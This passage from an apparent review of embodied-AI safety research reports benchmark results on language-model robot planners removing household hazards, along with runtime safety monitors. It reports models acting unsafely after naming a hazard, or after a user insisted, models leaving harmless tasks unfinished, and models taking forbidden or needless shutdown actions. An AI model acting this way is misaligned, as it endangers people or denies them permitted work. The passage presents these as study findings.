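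*Agent2World* (2025) gives figures for 103 of these domains. When a model wrote a description in a single attempt, the text scored 82.8 out of 100 for similarity to the correct version, but only 45.5% of the descriptions could run. Sending error messages back to the model raised this share to 78.2%. The content remained weaker, with an F1 score of 60.1. F1 combines the share of the model's entries that are correct with the share of correct entries that it included. A better method reached an F1 score of 69.6.

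Translating a goal is easier. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six models goals that video-game testers had written informally. Each model was right more than 92% of the time. But a goal supplies only the last kernel, and computing the others also requires the actions.

Small errors in the action descriptions can have large consequences. Suppose the model omits "pot on burner" from the preconditions of boiling. No other step in the kitchen plan needs that fact, so it disappears from every kernel, and the robot never checks on the pot after putting it down. An invented precondition would cause false alarms. If each description had a 90% chance of being correct, all six in the plan would be correct only 53% of the time. For this reason, *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) requires the corrected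 description to pass every test, even if its F1 score is high.

Even accurate descriptions may leave out effects that outlast a plan. *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge* (2024) defines effects as the changes that somebody wants an action to bring about, which excludes a burner left on after breakfast. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) points out that a score based on whether a planner reaches its goals would miss actions that contribute to no goal, so it also compares the written descriptions with a reference. The planner-based score would also miss an omitted side effect.

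The case for using language models is strongest for these side effects. A language model's training text includes many warnings about burners, so the model could add "the burner is off" to any cooking plan without anyone entering the rule by hand, as Bouguerra's system required. Experiments are needed to show whether a model adds the condition without being told to.

### IS-Bench and the stove left on

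Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *IS-Bench*, built a test of whether a simulated household robot removes hazards at the right time. It has 161 tasks with 388 hazards. The instructions are harmless, such as "cook noodles", and each hazard has a safety condition and a trigger:

- **Before a step.** If the robot is going to put an apple on a dirty plate, it must clean the plate first. Cleaning it afterwards counts as a failure, even though the final scene looks the same.
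- **After a step.** Once the robot has turned on the stove, a later action must turn it off.

About three quarters of the hazards are of the second kind. There is evidence that a language model can name such effects, because GPT-4o generated the safety principles behind the conditions, including that burners should be off after use. People then removed those that were very rare or hard to simulate, leaving 30.

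Models did much worse when they had to find the hazards in a particular task. Lu and colleagues asked each model, before it planned, to describe the safety issues it should consider. GPT-4o named 53% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 47%. Gemini 2.5 Pro named 66% when the images had boxes drawn around the objects, but 48% without the boxes. When given the full list of conditions, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro met more than 90% of those that applied. The researchers concluded that the main difficulty was noticing hazards, since the models could usually deal with one they knew about.

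*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (Sima, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. In the table, "safety reasoning" means the prompt instructed the model to consider hazards explicitly before acting.

| Model and prompt | Tested by | Tasks completed | Completed safely | Hazards removed before a step | Hazards removed after a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
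| GPT-4o, basic | Lu and colleagues | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, basic | Lu and colleagues | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, safety reasoning | Lu and colleagues | 75.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o, basic | Sima and colleagues | 77.7% | 35.3% | 15.4% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.2, basic | Sima and colleagues | 78.0% | 28.0% | 20.6% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.2, safety reasoning | Sima and colleagues | 74.7% | 45.3% | 39.3% | 77.2% |
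| Gemini 3.1 Pro, basic | Sima and colleagues | 88.0% | 25.8% | 21.3% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, safety reasoning | Sima and colleagues | 82.0% | 46.0% | 38.7% | 81.3% |

With a basic prompt, models removed between 61% and 91% of the hazards that remained after a step ended. The newer models were no better at this than GPT-4o. These scores date from July 2026 and do not include the leading models from the end of that year.

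Models may do better on hazards after a step because they have a written record of their own actions. If the record contains "turn on stove", a model can infer that the stove is on without looking, but a dirty plate appears only in the images. The hazards a model handles best are therefore the ones it caused itself. IS-Bench doesn't simulate anyone else who might turn a burner back on.

The test also allows long delays. A robot that lights the burner, serves the egg, washes up and then turns the burner off would pass, although it would violate the 60-second limit in the temporal-logic formula for the kitchen.

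### Remembering what is still on

A robot with a camera on its head can't see the stove burner while it is at the fridge. Sima and colleagues gave the planner a separate record of objects and their states, in which a running tap stays "on" after it goes out of view. After each action, a second vision-language model updates only the part of the record near the objects involved.

The software checks this record against a set of general rules. One forbids a flammable object next to a heat source, and it applies to any rag, sponge or oven with the right labels. Some rules apply only when the robot is about to take a certain action. Others treat a hazard as unresolved until the robot has dealt with it. When a rule applies, the software adds advice to the planner's prompt on how and when to remove the hazard. Firby had wanted a separate system for understanding the world, and this is a small version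 of it.

With this system, GPT-4o removed 97% of the hazards that outlasted a step, up from 72%, and completed 66% of tasks safely, up from 35%. Tests with a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, show which parts mattered:

| Version | Hazards removed after a step |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 46.2% |
| Rules without advice on how and when to act | 55.4% |
| Record of states without rules or advice | 57.5% |
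| Full system, but with the record rebuilt from the images at every step | 72.3% |
| Full system | 89.4% |

Even with the burner in the record, the planner often ignored remaining hazards once it had finished the main task. Early versions of the advice also led the robot to turn off a tap before the cup was full. The system improved its advice by checking completed runs against the rules.

The record can also go out of date. If a person turns the tap off while the robot is in another room, the record will still list the tap as running. Gat had warned about this kind of stored information. A test without other people cannot measure the problem.

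Other safety systems do not cover these hazards at all. *EMBGuard* (2026), which predicts whether each proposed action is safe, used only the 59 IS-Bench tasks with conditions that apply before a step. A guard like this can reject a dangerous action, but it cannot correct a planner that never proposes turning off the stove.

### When the model can see everything

Some of the failures in IS-Bench come from poor vision. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) removed that difficulty by giving models a complete written description of the kitchen. Each of the 243 tasks had about 12 possible hazards, five during the work and seven after it, such as an open fridge or a burner left on.

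With a basic prompt, Gemini 3 Pro completed 93% of the tasks but only 36% safely. Adding examples of safe plans, a summary of the test's hazard types, and a request to review the plan before submitting it raised the share of safe completions to 78%. Of the tasks that still ended unsafely, 62% failed because of what the robot had left behind. On average across the nine models, most unsafe tasks involved a hazard during the work. Gemini 3 Pro, the best planner, largely avoided those hazards with the expanded prompt, and its remaining failures mostly involved effects that no later step depends on.

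The same model recognised 99% of unsafe actions when given them one at a time, though it also rejected 23% of safe ones. Checking single actions therefore gives little indication of whether a long plan will end with everything switched off.

Models from late 2026 also show a gap between naming a hazard and acting on it. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six of them on eleven tasks. In one task, a robot holding a flammable aerosol can has just switched off a hob, and a person tells it to put the can down in front of it. The hob is still hot, so the danger comes from a lasting effect of an earlier step.

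The models chose to put the can on the hob in 6 of 60 attempts when asked in a text chat, and in 28 of 60 when controlling a simulated arm. Across all eleven tasks, the share of unsafe attempts rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the arm. These figures include attempts in which the model first refused, then complied when the person insisted.

In 73% of the unsafe attempts, the model had mentioned the hazard before going ahead. In another task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that mixing two liquids would produce chlorine gas, but decided to pour first and mention the gas in its report. If it had written down a condition to watch for, that condition would have been correct. DoReMi is safer in this respect because it automatically stops a skill when a constraint is violated. Alt suggests a similar safeguard, a monitor that checks each pouring or placing command against the robot's records.

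All of the increase came from the three models with publicly available weights. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol acted unsafely in at most 10% of attempts in any setting, but they left 28% and 20% of harmless tasks unfinished when controlling the arm. Claude Fable 5.2 acted unsafely in 11% to 31% of attempts, depending on the setting, and did so mostly when the person insisted.

### The time a check takes

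Each of DoReMi's questions took just under 0.1 seconds, so one copy of the detector could check two conditions in each 0.2-second interval. Before the kitchen robot fetches the egg, its kernel has four facts. Checking them one at a time would take up to 0.4 seconds, and the list would grow with the plan. The real humanoid exchanged messages with models on remote computers only once a second.

Frequent checks also give more chances for a false alarm. A 30-second walk has 150 checks at DoReMi's rate. If each check had a 1% chance of a wrong "no" and the errors were independent, 78% of walks would end in a needless stop. Requiring two "no" answers in a row before stopping would cut this to about 1.5% and delay a real alarm by 0.2 seconds. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because a confusing view usually lasts for more than one image.

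Code-as-Monitor avoids most of the repeated computation by calling the large model only once per step. When the task was to put a pen in a holder, its runs averaged 102 seconds, compared with 178 for DoReMi, and used less than half as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes). Part of the saving came from catching problems earlier.

Monitoring can be faster without written conditions. *ReAP* (2026) notes that many image-based monitors use models with billions of parameters, making them much slower than small detectors. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) instead reads a VLA's internal activity to estimate how far the task has advanced, and reports a problem when progress is abnormal. It ran between 5 and 20,000 times faster than a separate large model and needed only successful runs for training. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.79 in simulation and 0.78 on real tasks. But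 progress on the current instruction doesn't indicate the state of a burner used three steps earlier, so a detector like this can't replace a list of conditions that still apply after a step ends.

Looking more carefully also takes time, and the hazard may get worse in the meantime. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a house in which pans heat up and leaks spread while the robot decides what to do. Temporal-logic formulas score the whole run, so a robot still fails if a pan catches fire after the robot has stopped acting. In one task, oil ignites 170 seconds after the smoke alarm sounds. In others, ordinary cooking or a faulty sensor sets off the same alarm, and turning off the stove is a mistake.

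The best of six models, Astra, fully succeeded in 12 of the 20 tasks. Across all the models, forbidden actions caused more than twice as many failures as missing actions. Astra and two other models switched off the stove or the water main before taking any pictures, even when nothing was wrong.
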